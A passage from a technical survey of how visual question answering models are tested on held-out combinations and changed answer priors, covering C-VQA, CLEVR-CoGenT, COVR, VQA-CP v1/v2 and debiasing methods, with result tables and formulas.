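The Neural Module Networks model had the smallest overall drop of the five, but it still lost 5.8 points, only about one point less than MCB. A parser breaks the question into parts, and the model assembles a network from matching modules, such as one that finds dogs and one that counts. This design seems well suited to the test because, in principle, a module that recognizes green should work on plates as well as apples.

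Agrawal and colleagues suspect the recurrent network, which is separate from the modules. It encodes the whole question, and the model adds the result to the modules' output before choosing an answer. This helps with grammar, such as choosing between "kite" and "kites", but it also lets the model learn the answer prior. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't report results for a version without the recurrent network. Later tests on synthetic images suggest that the modules can also learn the wrong associations.

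### Does C-VQA change the answer prior?

Two papers by the same four researchers disagree on how much the answer distribution for a given question type changes between training and test in C-VQA. *C-VQA* describes the distributions as significantly different and gives the example of "what sport", where the most frequent answer changes from "tennis" to "skiing". *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* says the distributions don't change much, so models that rely on priors can still do well.

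The scores mostly support the later view. The five models still answered 67% to 73% of yes/no questions correctly on C-VQA. On VQA-CP v1, which the researchers designed to change the usual answer, four of the models answered only 35% to 39% of them correctly. C-VQA therefore seems to have changed the prior sharply for some question types, such as "is it", but left it usable for many others.

Neither paper reports a blind baseline for C-VQA, which would have given more direct evidence. A tester who builds a similar split should include one, and can also measure the change for each question type:

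d = ½ Σₐ |p_train(a) − p_test(a)|

where p_train(a) and p_test(a) are the shares of answer a in the two sets. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. If the accuracy drop is concentrated in question types with a large d, much of it probably comes from the changed prior.

### Holding out combinations of attributes

Synthetic images give the tester full control over which combinations occur. *CLEVR* (2016) introduced a dataset of computer-rendered scenes containing cubes, cylinders and spheres, with automatically generated questions. Its compositional test, CLEVR-CoGenT, has two conditions:

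| Shape | Condition A (training) | Condition B (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes | gray, blue, brown, yellow | red, green, purple, cyan |
| Cylinders | red, green, purple, cyan | gray, blue, brown, yellow |
| Spheres | all eight colors | all eight colors |

All eight colors occur as training answers, so a failure can't be explained by an answer missing from training. The spheres serve as a control. One early model with attention correctly answered 85% of questions about the color of cubes or cylinders in condition A and 51% in condition B, while its accuracy on spheres stayed about the same.

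Later models answer nearly every question in condition A correctly and still lose accuracy in condition B. Du, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA*, compared results for models trained only on condition A:

| Model | Approach | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NS-VQA | Runs a program on a structured description of the scene | 99.8% | 63.9% |
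| TbD | Assembles modules according to a program | 98.8% | 75.4% |
| MDETR | Pretrained to link words to image regions | 99.8% | 76.7% |
| FiLM | Adjusts image processing to the question | 98.3% | 78.8% |
| LXMERT | Pretrained on images and text | 99.1% | 86.7% |
| DEAL | Trained with artificially altered concepts | 99.2% | 88.2% |

These figures cover all questions, including those about spheres, so they understate the problem for cubes and cylinders. During training, DEAL, which is Du and colleagues' own method, changes some of the internal features that represent concepts and requires the answer to change accordingly. Without DEAL, the same network scored 84.3% in condition B, so the method recovered about four points and left an 11-point gap.

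The two program-based models had the largest drops in this table, although both follow a program that lays out the reasoning steps. *Transparency by Design* (2018), which introduced TbD, traced the model's drop to shape recognition. The model could identify a color on any shape, but could reliably identify a shape only in colors it had seen on that shape. Its shape modules had partly learned to detect color. Dividing a model into modules therefore doesn't guarantee that each one learns only the concept it is named after.

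*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) describes how to vary the difficulty of such a test by reserving 20% of the combinations of object properties for testing and training models on smaller and smaller subsets of the rest. This shows how many combinations a model must train on before it can handle new ones, which a single split like CoGenT can't show.

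### Holding out words

Other splits hold out whole words. For *Zero-Shot Visual Question Answering* (2016), Teney and van den Hengel rearranged the multiple-choice dataset Visual7W so that every test item contains at least one word absent from all training questions and answers. They chose these words from those occurring fewer than 20 times in the dataset. The held-out concepts may still appear in training images, since the rule applies only to text.

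Their baseline scored 64.7% on the standard split and 54.1% on the new one. The overall score is hard to interpret because unseen words can appear in any part of an item. The question contains one in 20% of test items, the correct answer in 22% and a wrong option in 87%. The baseline scored 40.3% when the correct answer contained an unseen word, compared with 92.6% for humans. A version that received only the four options still scored 46.5% over the whole test, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

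One of their modifications, a different way of comparing options with the question and image, raised the overall score to 55.3% but lowered accuracy on unseen correct answers to 32.5%. It may have made the model better at rejecting options with unfamiliar words, which helps on most of this test but hurts when the unfamiliar option is correct. Anyone reporting a result on this split should also give the subset scores.

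In *Zero-Shot Transfer VQA Dataset*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2018) held each selected word out of either the training questions or the training answers, but not both. Their dataset, ZST-VQA, uses questions from VQA v1. Some words, such as "sunglasses", occur in training questions but not in training answers, and the model needs them as answers in the test. Others occur only in training answers and appear in test questions. The researchers listed the words that occur in both questions and answers, sampled 10% of them and assigned half to each group.

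| Model | Ordinary test questions | New words in the question | New words in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic v1 model | 47.72% | 40.03% | 0.00% |
| SAN | 48.70% | 41.63% | 0.00% |
| HieCoAtt | 41.70% | 35.46% | 0.00% |

The models lost only six to eight points when the question contained an unfamiliar word, presumably because the other words often gave enough information. They scored zero when the required answers weren't on their answer lists, which came from the training answers.

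Li and colleagues then added the missing answers to the list, gave each word the same vector in questions and answers, and removed the bias term that can make an answer less likely regardless of the input. Accuracy remained at 0.00%. Training only lowers the score of an answer that is never correct in the training data, as the gradient in the previous section implies. SAN gave the new answers lower scores than the familiar ones even on questions whose correct answer was a new one, and for a picture of a man wearing sunglasses it answered "frisbee".

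Generative models can have a related problem. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes experiments that combine a pretrained vision model with a pretrained language model, both of which had already learned a concept such as "zebra". When the researchers removed that concept from the image-text pairs used to connect the two, the combined model failed to detect it. This test is stricter than ZST-VQA because the concept doesn't appear in either the images or the text of the training pairs.

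### Holding out question structures

A test question can also combine familiar reasoning steps in a new way. A model may have learned "all" from "All birds are black" and more detailed descriptions from "No man that is next to a horse is standing", but never have been trained on a sentence that combines them, such as "All computer mice that are on a mouse pad are black".

*COVR* (Bogin, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) builds a dataset for this kind of test from real photographs with annotated objects and relations. Each question comes with a program that lists its reasoning steps, so a tester can hold out any combination of steps. The questions refer to up to five images, some of them distractors chosen to resemble the relevant ones.

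They compared a pretrained model, VisualBERT, in three versions: one that saw only the text, one trained without the held-out combination, and one trained on the same amount of data with the combination included. All three answered the same test questions. The generalization score is the share of the possible improvement over the text-only version that the model achieves without having seen the combination:

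score = (held out − text only) / (included − text only)

| Held out from training | Text only | Held out | Included | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of familiar words | 47.5% | 69.3% | 71.0% | 93% |
| Counting objects with a given attribute | 41.2% | 58.7% | 62.6% | 82% |
| 20% of program structures | 43.8% | 49.5% | 61.5% | 32% |
| "All" with a detailed description | 50.8% | 57.7% | 77.3% | 26% |
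| Yes/no questions about an attribute | 49.6% | 0.0% | 75.4% | below 0 |

New pairs of words, the case most like C-VQA, caused little difficulty, but new structures often did. The zero in the last row is far below the roughly 50% that guessing would give. The model had seen questions such as "Is the table that is under donuts dark or tan?", so it may have answered "Is the towel that is on a floor pink?" with a color instead of yes or no.

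### Unusual combinations and current models

Du and colleagues' models are small by the standards of 2026, and CLEVR's questions are no longer hard. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a vision-language model with only 3 billion parameters answered most of them correctly in a single step. Running such a model on condition B would not test new combinations, because its pretraining data could easily include red cubes. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) criticizes earlier research for often failing to verify that the test combinations were new to the pretrained model.

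One alternative is to test combinations that are rare in the world and therefore probably rare in the training data. *CDH-Bench* (2026) compares accuracy on images with unusual and usual attributes, counts and relations. A five-legged dog, for instance, would have an unusual count. Its results include these models, which were current in early 2026:

| Model | Yes/no, unusual | Yes/no, usual | Multiple choice, unusual | Multiple choice, usual |
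|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.33% | 87.67% | 81.67% | 89.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83.67% | 91.33% | 71.67% | 94.33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.67% | 93.33% | 58.86% | 94.65% |

GPT-5.4 lost about 30 points on unusual images in the yes/no format and 36 in multiple choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on unusual images in the yes/no format but 7 points worse in multiple choice, so yes/no questions alone would not have revealed its weakness. The weakness persisted in some strong models, but its size varied greatly between them.

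Where pretraining data are public, a tester can measure how rare a combination is. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, used pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a) and p(b) are the shares of captions that contain each word, and p(a, b) is the share that contains both. Dividing by p(a) p(b) separates rare combinations from rare words. Qu and Xie trained a version of LLaVA-1.5, an older vision-language model, with an image encoder pretrained on 400 million public image-caption pairs. On VQA v2 questions without yes/no answers, its accuracy was 15 points lower for the 5% of questions with the lowest average PMI than for the 5% with the highest. The gap was 4 points for yes/no questions.

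Questions about rare combinations could also be harder for other reasons. But Qu and Xie found a similar gap of 14 points when they tested an image encoder on generated pictures that paired a target object with objects that commonly or rarely appear with it. So the effect seems to come at least partly from the combination.

### What these splits miss

C-VQA treats words as concepts, so whether a combination counts as new depends on wording. "Couch" and "sofa" count as different concepts, and a test pair can count as new just because the training set phrases the same question differently. The split also ignores what the images show, so a training image may contain a green plate as long as no training question about the plate's color has the answer "green". Even a concept that counts as covered may have little visual support. For example, "plate" might occur only in questions about how many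 plates there are.

Another problem is that real photographs showing different combinations usually differ in many other ways too. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) addressed this for a related task, matching images to captions. It used generated pairs of images that differ in a single edit, such as the color of one tin. On average, 8% of the pixels differ within a pair, compared with 97% in earlier benchmarks. All 22 models tested, which encode images and captions separately, performed at or below chance despite high scores on earlier tests. The result doesn't apply directly to models that answer questions, but similar image pairs could be used for VQA.

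C-VQA also measures its drops by comparing scores on two different sets of test questions, one of which may be harder. COVR avoids this by giving the same questions to a model that has seen the held-out combinations. A tester can do the same with a split like C-VQA by setting aside part of each test group and training a second model of the same design on a mixture that includes those questions, keeping the total amount of training data the same. Both models then answer the remaining test questions, and the difference between their scores estimates how much the first model's score falls because it never saw the pairs. That difference still includes the effect of any change in the answer prior, so the blind baseline should also be trained on each of the two training sets.

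## Building a test split in which the usual answer changes

In C-VQA, the usual answer to many question types stayed the same from training to test, so a model could still do fairly well by guessing it. The same four researchers then introduced two splits that remove this advantage, VQA-CP v1 and VQA-CP v2 (CP stands for "changing priors"), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. They reasoned that a model that answers "white" because the plate looks white should also recognize a black plate, even if "white" was the usual answer in training.

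VQA-CP v2 became the standard out-of-distribution test for VQA, according to *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. It is still used, for instance in *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias* (Zhao and Jiang, 2026).

### How the split keeps answers apart

The construction has four steps:

1. Merge the training and validation sets of VQA v1 (for VQA-CP v1) or VQA v2 (for VQA-CP v2). The original test sets are no use here because their answers aren't public.
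2. Put all questions with the same question type and the same correct answer into one group. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go together if both have the answer "white". If the dog is black, its question belongs to a different group.
3. Assign the groups with the greedy algorithm from C-VQA, which puts each group in the test set unless it has already moved that group into training to supply missing words. Here, only the words in question types and answers count.
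4. Stop when the test set has about a third of the data, and put all remaining groups in training.

VQA-CP groups questions much more broadly than C-VQA. It puts every question that begins "What color is the" and has the answer "green" in the same split, while C-VQA could put questions about green plates in the test set and questions about green apples in training.

Six invented groups show the result:

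| Group | Question type | Answer | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "what sport is" | skiing | test |
| B | "what sport is" | tennis | training |
| C | "what is the man" | skiing | training |
| D | "is there a" | yes | test |
| E | "is there a" | no | training |
| F | "is the" | yes | training |

Group A goes into the test set first, so the training set must contain "what", "sport", "is" and "skiing". B and C each contain three of these words. If the algorithm breaks the tie by order, B goes into training, and C follows because it contains "skiing". D then goes into the test set. E goes into training because it contains "there" and "a", and F because it contains "yes". Every word in the test groups now occurs in training, but the only correct answer there is "tennis" for "what sport is" and "no" for "is there a".

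In both VQA-CP v1 and VQA-CP v2, the most frequent training answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis". The most frequent test answer is "skiing" in v1 and "baseball" in v2. The usual answer can also change for a single question. *Discovering the Unknown Knowns* (2021) gives the example of "What color is the banana?" in VQA-CP v2, for which the usual answer is "yellow" in the training split and "green" in the test split.

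Some later descriptions understate the change. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that combine images and text, describes a training set with 80% yellow bananas and a test set with 20%. But the procedure never divides a group, so for a given question type, "yellow" is a correct answer in either training or the test, but not both. This makes the test much harder, because even a 20% share in training would have given the model examples to learn from.

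Yes/no questions are the extreme case. If "yes" is the test answer for a question type, "no" is the only correct answer the model can have seen for that type in training. Only the answers of a few dissenting annotators in the training data contradict the rule that such questions have the answer "no". A model trained on graded targets can learn a little from those answers, because "yes" gets a target above zero when two annotators wrote it.

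### Size, images and coverage

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* gives these approximate sizes:

| Split | Part | Images | Questions | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v1 | Training | 118,000 | 245,000 | 2.5 million |
| VQA-CP v1 | Test | 87,000 | 125,000 | 1.3 million |
| VQA-CP v2 | Training | 121,000 | 438,000 | 4.4 million |
| VQA-CP v2 | Test | 98,000 | 220,000 | 2.2 million |

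*MUTANT* (Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) instead gives 245,000 training questions for VQA-CP v2, which is the figure for v1. The original count of 438,000 must be right, because the training and test questions have to add up to the total in VQA v2, which they came from. *Language bias in Visual Question Answering* (2021), a survey, lists 443,757 training and 214,354 validation questions for VQA v2, or about 658,000 in total, which matches 438,000 training plus 220,000 test questions.

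The training and test parts share most of their images. Guo and colleagues put the total for VQA-CP v2 at about 122,000 images, so roughly 97,000 of the 98,000 test images must also occur in training, with other questions. The split's designers intended this overlap. They wanted to change the answers while keeping the same kind of images, so that unfamiliar scenes couldn't explain a drop in accuracy. As a result, the split can't measure how well a model handles unfamiliar scenes.

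Missing answers can't explain much of a drop either. The 1,000 most frequent training answers cover 95.07% of the test answers in VQA-CP v1 and 95.72% in VQA-CP v2. Hu and colleagues found only 88% coverage for a list of this length on ordinary VQA v2, presumably because they counted answers differently. The split therefore tests how much a model relies on the answer prior and hardly tests what happens when an answer is missing from the list. Testing that requires a different dataset or a split that holds out words.

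### How far accuracy fell

The researchers trained each model once on the ordinary training set and once on the VQA-CP training set. They tested the first version on the ordinary validation questions and the second on the VQA-CP test questions.

| Predictor | v1 | VQA-CP v1 | v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer per question type | 35.13% | 8.39% | 32.06% | 8.76% |
| Question-only network | 48.23% | 20.16% | 43.01% | 15.95% |
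| Basic v1 model | 54.40% | 23.51% | 51.61% | 19.73% |
| Neural Module Networks | 54.83% | 29.64% | 51.62% | 27.47% |
| SAN | 55.86% | 26.88% | 52.02% | 24.96% |
| MCB | 60.97% | 34.39% | 59.71% | 36.33% |

All four models that use the image lost between 23 and 32 points on VQA-CP, compared with 6 to 11 on C-VQA. The basic model had the largest drop on both versions of VQA-CP, perhaps because it has no attention mechanism and so makes less use of the image. SAN was slightly ahead of Neural Module Networks on the ordinary data but fell two to three points behind on VQA-CP.

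The first row should ideally fall to zero, since the most frequent training answer for a question type is never the correct answer in the test. It stays above zero because annotators disagree, and a minority answer still earns partial credit. On VQA-CP v2, this baseline scores 19.36% on yes/no questions, 11.70% on number questions and 2.39% on "other" questions. Annotators who disagree with the majority on a yes/no question have only one other answer to give, so they often match the baseline, whereas on open questions they can write almost anything.

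The same breakdown for VQA-CP v2 shows where the other predictors lost accuracy. Each cell gives the score on ordinary VQA v2, then the score on VQA-CP v2.

| Predictor | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only network | 67.95% → 35.09% | 30.97% → 11.63% | 27.20% → 7.11% |
| Basic v1 model | 73.06% → 34.25% | 34.41% → 11.39% | 39.85% → 14.41% |
| Neural Module Networks | 73.38% → 38.94% | 33.23% → 11.92% | 39.93% → 25.72% |
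| SAN | 68.89% → 38.35% | 34.55% → 11.14% | 43.80% → 21.74% |
| MCB | 77.91% → 41.01% | 37.47% → 11.96% | 51.76% → 40.57% |

The yes/no scores are lower than the almost 60% that random guessing would get, given that a correct answer receives close to full credit and a wrong one about 19% on average. Every model's answer list includes "yes" and "no", which also confirms that missing answers aren't the main problem. On VQA-CP v1, accuracy on "is there a" questions fell by about 70 points for every model, because the usual answer was "no" in training and "yes" in the test.

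On number questions, no model did noticeably better than the baseline that always gives the most frequent answer. Zhao and Jiang report that models answer most counting questions on VQA-CP v2 with "2", which is frequent in training. They also found one feature inside UpDn whose strength rises with the number of objects. After training on VQA-CP v2, however, the feature was stronger for "2" than for "1", and the same disorder was already present in the features from the image. This suggests that the skewed training answers distorted what the model learned about the images, as well as adding a preference for "2". The evidence is a comparison of average activations, so it doesn't show how much of the failure this feature causes.

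MCB lost only 11 points on "other" questions, and its lead over the question-only network on them grew from 25 points on ordinary v2 to 33 on VQA-CP v2. So MCB was using the image on many of these questions, which the overall score alone doesn't show. Its low overall score comes mostly from yes/no and number questions.

More powerful models had the same problem. Gokhale and colleagues report 63.48% on v2 and 39.74% on VQA-CP v2 for UpDn, and 74.16% and 46.23% for the pretrained LXMERT. LXMERT's 42.84% on yes/no questions is still below chance. Debiasing methods, which try to stop a model from relying on the answer prior, have since reached 72% overall with LXMERT, although many of them exploit the way the split was built.

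### GVQA, a model that separates looking from answering

The researchers also proposed a model of their own, Grounded Visual Question Answering (GVQA). They argue that a question gives two kinds of information. "What color is the plate?" tells the model what to look at (the plate) and what kind of answer to give (a color). An ordinary classification model learns both together, so it can also learn that plates are usually white. GVQA handles them in separate parts:

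1. A question classifier decides whether the question is a yes/no question. It is right more than 99% of the time.
2. The visual concept classifier receives the image and the question without its opening words. It finds the relevant region with SAN's attention mechanism and gives separate scores to about 2,000 concepts. For a question about a dog, these might include "black", "dog" and "furry".
3. For open questions, the answer cluster predictor reads the whole question but doesn't see the image. It chooses one of 50 clusters of similar answers, such as colors.
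4. The answer predictor combines the two results and scores 998 answers, the 1,000 most frequent ones without "yes" and "no". If the dog's region looks black and furry and the question asks for a color, the answer should be "black".

Yes/no questions skip the last two steps. A grammatical rule picks out the concept to check, such as "green" in "Is the cone green?", and a small network compares it with the recognized concepts and outputs "yes" or "no".

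This design keeps the question's opening words out of the part that processes the image, so that part can't learn to connect "what color is the" with "white". It needs no extra labels, because the concepts come from the training questions and answers. For example, if the answer to a question is "red", the classifier treats "red" as present and all other colors as absent.

GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 24.96% for SAN, the model it builds on. On VQA-CP v1, GVQA scored 39.23% and SAN scored 26.88%. Nearly all of the improvement was on yes/no questions, where accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rose from 38.35% to 57.99%. Accuracy on "other" questions rose by only 0.4 points, and MCB still scored five points higher than GVQA overall.

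GVQA's yes/no accuracy of 57.99% is about what random guessing would achieve. The model may have gained most of those points by no longer following the training prior. When the researchers replaced the grammatical rule with a network that processes the whole question, yes/no accuracy on VQA-CP v1 fell from 64.72% to 35.96%, about the same as SAN's. But GVQA did learn something from the images, since it answered 72.03% of yes/no questions correctly on ordinary v2, three points more than SAN.

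The small gain on "other" questions may be due to the answer cluster predictor, which chose the right cluster for only 51.33% of open questions on VQA-CP v2. When asked for the most prominent ingredient of a dish, GVQA recognized both carrots and pasta, but the predictor predicted that the answer would be a vegetable, so the model answered "carrots" instead of the correct "pasta". GVQA's intermediate results make it possible to trace such errors, which is an advantage over SAN, which produces no comparable results.

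Hiding a question's opening words from an ordinary model helps much less. SAN gained only 1.4 points on VQA-CP v2 this way. GVQA's design also hurt its accuracy on ordinary data, where following the prior still helps, and it scored 4.7 points below SAN on v1 and 3.8 points below on v2.

To check that the result didn't depend on one particular split, the researchers compared the two models on four versions of VQA-CP v2, made with different random seeds:

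| Version of the split | SAN | GVQA | GVQA's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 24.96% | 31.30% | 6.3 |
| Second | 26.07% | 32.40% | 6.3 |
| Third | 22.69% | 33.78% | 11.1 |
| Fourth | 24.19% | 28.99% | 4.8 |
| Average | 24.48% | 31.62% | 7.1 |

GVQA scored higher on every version of the split, but its lead ranged from 4.8 to 11.1 points. Most later papers report results only on the official split, and a lead of one or two points there might disappear on another version. Anyone building a new split of this kind should make several versions and report how much the results vary.

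### What the split leaves untested

VQA-CP changes only the relation between a question's opening words and its answer. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model can use many other shortcuts, such as answering "green" whenever the question contains the word "grass". Such a model could get "What color is the grass?" right on VQA-CP without looking at the image, if it had learned the connection from questions with different opening words. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021) raises the same concern about shortcuts that combine the question with something in the image, like a racket in a question about sports. A good score on VQA-CP is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped using shortcuts in general.

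How much the usual answer changes also depends on how question types are defined. "How many" and "how many people are in" count as different types, so "3" may be a test answer for one and a training answer for the other. A model that treats all counting questions alike would then have trained on "3" as a correct answer. A tester could make the change more consistent by merging types that ask for the same kind of information, although this would leave fewer, larger groups to assign.

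Neither version has an official validation set for choosing a model's settings. Developers can hold out some of the training questions, but the usual answers to these are the same as in training, so the settings that work best on them may work poorly on the test set. Many have chosen settings using the test set instead, which makes its results less reliable.

The split also can't be used to test a model already trained on ordinary v2. About two thirds of the questions in VQA-CP v2 came from the v2 training set, so such a model has probably seen about two thirds of the VQA-CP v2 test questions with their answers. As Si and colleagues explain, the VQA-CP v2 training set also contains questions from the v2 validation set, so researchers have to train a second copy of the model to report its ordinary accuracy. The drops in the tables above are therefore differences between two copies of a model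 trained on different data.

By holding out a random part of the VQA-CP training set, researchers can compare a single trained model's in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues held out 8,000 questions. The same trained UpDn model scored 64.73% on those questions and 38.82% on the VQA-CP v2 test set, so the large drop remains when the training data are the same.

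## Checking whether a high score on a changed-answer split is earned

A model can score well on VQA-CP without using the image any better than before. In the earlier plate example, a model that follows the visual evidence scores 75% whether white or black plates are more common. A model that ignores the image and always answers "black" beats it on the test with 80%, but scores only 20% on data like the training data.

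Debiasing methods have raised the accuracy of UpDn, the classifier most of them build on, from about 40% to over 60% on VQA-CP v2. To judge such a score, a tester needs to know how the method treats answers that are common in training and how the same trained model performs on test data where answers follow the training distribution.

### How the main methods work

In RUBi, a question-only branch adjusts the loss during training. Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, multiply the model's raw scores by a mask that depends only on the question:

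masked scores = f(v, q) × σ(g(q))

Here f(v, q) is the model's list of scores for image v and question q, g is the branch, and the sigmoid σ gives each answer a mask value between 0 and 1. For "What color is the banana?", the mask is high for "yellow". If the banana is yellow, the mask raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.80 to 0.94, and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06. The model therefore learns little from this example. If the banana is green, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20, so the model learns more. Cadene and colleagues remove the branch after training.

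Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a predictor that sees only the question type. They then combine its probabilities b with the main model's probabilities p in a product of experts:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

The plate example shows why this can work. When a plate looks black, the correct probabilities in training are 57% for "white" and 43% for "black". The prior already gives 80% to "white" and 20% to "black", so the main model only has to give them 25% and 75% (0.8 × 0.25 and 0.2 × 0.75 are in the ratio 57 to 43). The main model therefore answers "black" when the prior is removed.

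The product assumes that, for a given answer, the question type and the rest of the input are independent. If they aren't, the main model can learn to cancel the prior. In an experiment on text with three possible labels, it gave the label suggested by an unreliable cue a probability of 22.5%, when 33% would have been right. Clark and colleagues therefore let the model decide how much to trust the prior, using a learned weight g(x):

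p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

The model can bypass this method, called Learned-Mixin, by setting g(x) to zero and learning the prior itself. Learned-Mixin+H therefore adds a penalty, w × H(softmax(g(x) log b)), where H is the entropy. Entropy is highest when all answers are equally likely, as they are when g(x) is zero. Clark and colleagues chose the weight w on the test set, and they call this an important caveat.

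CF-VQA keeps the question-only branch and subtracts its effect at test time. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, argue that discarding the branch also discards useful information, such as that a "what color" question needs a color. Their model has separate scores for the question (z_q), the image (z_v) and the two together (z_k). In the version called SUM, the final score of an answer is

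log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k) − log σ(z_q + 2c)

where the learned constant c stands in for the missing image information. Suppose c is 0 and the question gives "yellow" a score of 3 and "green" a score of −1. If the image adds nothing to "yellow" and 2 to "green", "yellow" leads before the subtraction, at −0.05 against −0.31. After it, "green" leads by 1.00 to 0.

However, log σ never exceeds 0, so the image can add very little to the score of an answer that the question already favors. In this example, no image could raise the final score of "yellow" above 0.05. If the banana is clearly yellow and the image adds 3 to "yellow" but only 0.1 to "green", the final scores are 0.046 and 0.072, and the model answers "green". SUM can therefore favor answers that were rare in training even when the image contradicts them. Niu and colleagues also tested a version called HM, which combines the three parts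 by multiplying their sigmoids.

Other methods add training examples. *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2020) introduced CSS, which hides important objects in an image or important words in a question and changes the answer. The extended version, *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021), describes four steps for images: select objects that might matter to the question, measure how much each contributes to the answer, choose the critical ones, and assign new target answers. For example, if a white plate is hidden, "white" should no longer be a correct answer to a question about its color.

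Gokhale and colleagues' method, MUTANT, makes larger changes. It removes objects and fills in the background, inverts colors, and negates or masks parts of questions to produce 679,000 extra examples. Niu and colleagues object that such methods change the training answers, even though VQA-CP is meant to test whether a model can learn from biased data. The objection matters for comparing methods, but less for someone who wants a more reliable model.

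HINT and SCR use human explanations to direct the model's attention. *Taking a HINT* (2019) introduced HINT, and Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, introduced SCR. Both rely on how sensitive an answer's probability is to each image region, which SCR computes by summing the gradient over the region's features:

S(a, vᵢ) = Σ ∂P(a) / ∂vᵢ

HINT penalizes the model if the correct answer's sensitivity to each image region ranks the regions differently from human attention maps, which cover about 9% of the VQA-CP data. SCR requires only that the region the correct answer is most sensitive to be an important one. It also penalizes wrong answers that score higher than the correct one and are more sensitive to that region. In Wu and Mooney's example of a man eating a banana, the ordinary model relies on the banana region but answers "hot dog", which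 is a more common answer in training.

These are the scores with UpDn as the base model. The last column is for a second copy trained on ordinary VQA v2.

| Method | VQA-CP v2, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 39.74% | 42.27% | 11.93% | 46.05% | 63.48% |
| RUBi | 44.23% | 67.05% | 17.48% | 39.61% | – |
| HINT | 46.73% | 67.27% | 10.61% | 45.88% | 63.38% |
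| SCR | 49.45% | 72.36% | 10.93% | 48.02% | 62.2% |
| Learned-Mixin | 48.78% | 72.78% | 14.61% | 45.58% | 63.26% |
| Learned-Mixin+H | 52.01% | 72.58% | 31.12% | 46.97% | 56.35% |
| CF-VQA (HM) | 49.74% | 74.81% | 18.46% | 45.19% | 63.73% |
| CF-VQA (SUM) | 53.55% | 91.15% | 13.03% | 44.97% | 63.54% |
| CSS | 58.95% | 84.37% | 49.42% | 48.21% | 59.91% |
| MUTANT | 61.72% | 88.90% | 49.68% | 50.78% | 62.56% |

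All the methods gained at least 24 points on yes/no questions. On "other" questions, the changes ranged from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 4.7.

### Three flaws in the usual test

In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues identify three practices that make such scores misleading:

- Developers rely on how the split was made. Because the usual answers change, a method gains accuracy just by making common training answers less likely, whether its developers intended this or not.
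- They choose settings on the test set, including how strongly to apply a method and when to stop training.
- They measure in-distribution accuracy on a different copy of the model, retrained on VQA v2. The answers there are more balanced, so a method that works against common answers has less effect, and the retrained copy doesn't show the damage.

To show how much these practices can matter, Teney and colleagues built some deliberately useless predictors.

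### Guessing the opposite of the training answers

Their inverted random guesser never sees the image and reads only the opening words of the question:

1. Count how often each answer occurs with each of the 65 question types in the VQA-CP training set.
2. Discard the rarest answers, which leaves "yes", "no", "1", "2", "3" and 1,100 others.
3. Replace each count n with 1/n, leave zeros at zero, and rescale the results into probabilities.
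4. For each test question, draw an answer at random from the probabilities for its type.

Suppose that for "is there a" questions, "no" has a count of 900 and "yes" a count of 100, perhaps from annotators who disagreed with the majority. An ordinary random guesser would answer "no" 90% of the time, while the inverted one would answer "yes" 90% of the time.

The next table compares it with other baselines. All were trained on VQA-CP v2. Each cell gives accuracy on held-out training questions (in-distribution), then on the VQA-CP test set (out-of-distribution).

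| Predictor | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 37.62% → 10.44% | 70.10% → 25.87% | 32.79% → 9.27% | 10.55% → 2.57% |
| Inverted random guesser | 24.35% → 31.81% | 55.36% → 83.25% | 11.12% → 49.30% | 0.00% → 0.02% |
| UpDn | 64.73% → 38.82% | 79.45% → 42.98% | 49.59% → 12.18% | 55.66% → 43.95% |
| UpDn, top answer masked | 30.90% → 40.61% | 44.12% → 82.44% | 25.00% → 27.63% | 20.85% → 22.26% |
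| UpDn, random images, λ = 5 | 59.28% → 51.15% | 70.66% → 75.06% | 43.06% → 24.30% | 53.40% → 45.99% |
| UpDn, random images, λ = 12 | 54.24% → 55.37% | 64.22% → 83.89% | 34.40% → 41.60% | 50.46% → 44.20% |

The inverted guesser scores 83.25% on yes/no questions because avoiding one answer leaves the other. On number questions, only three numbers remain after the rare answers are removed, and avoiding the most common one leaves two, which fits the guesser's score of 49.30%. "Other" questions have too many possible answers for this to work, so the guesser scores 0.02% on them.

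CSS scores 84.37% on yes/no questions and 49.42% on number questions, almost exactly the same as the guesser. These two scores aren't evidence that CSS does anything better than guessing, though they don't prove that it works by guessing. Only its 48.21% on "other" questions couldn't have come from a guesser, and that score is just two points above UpDn's.

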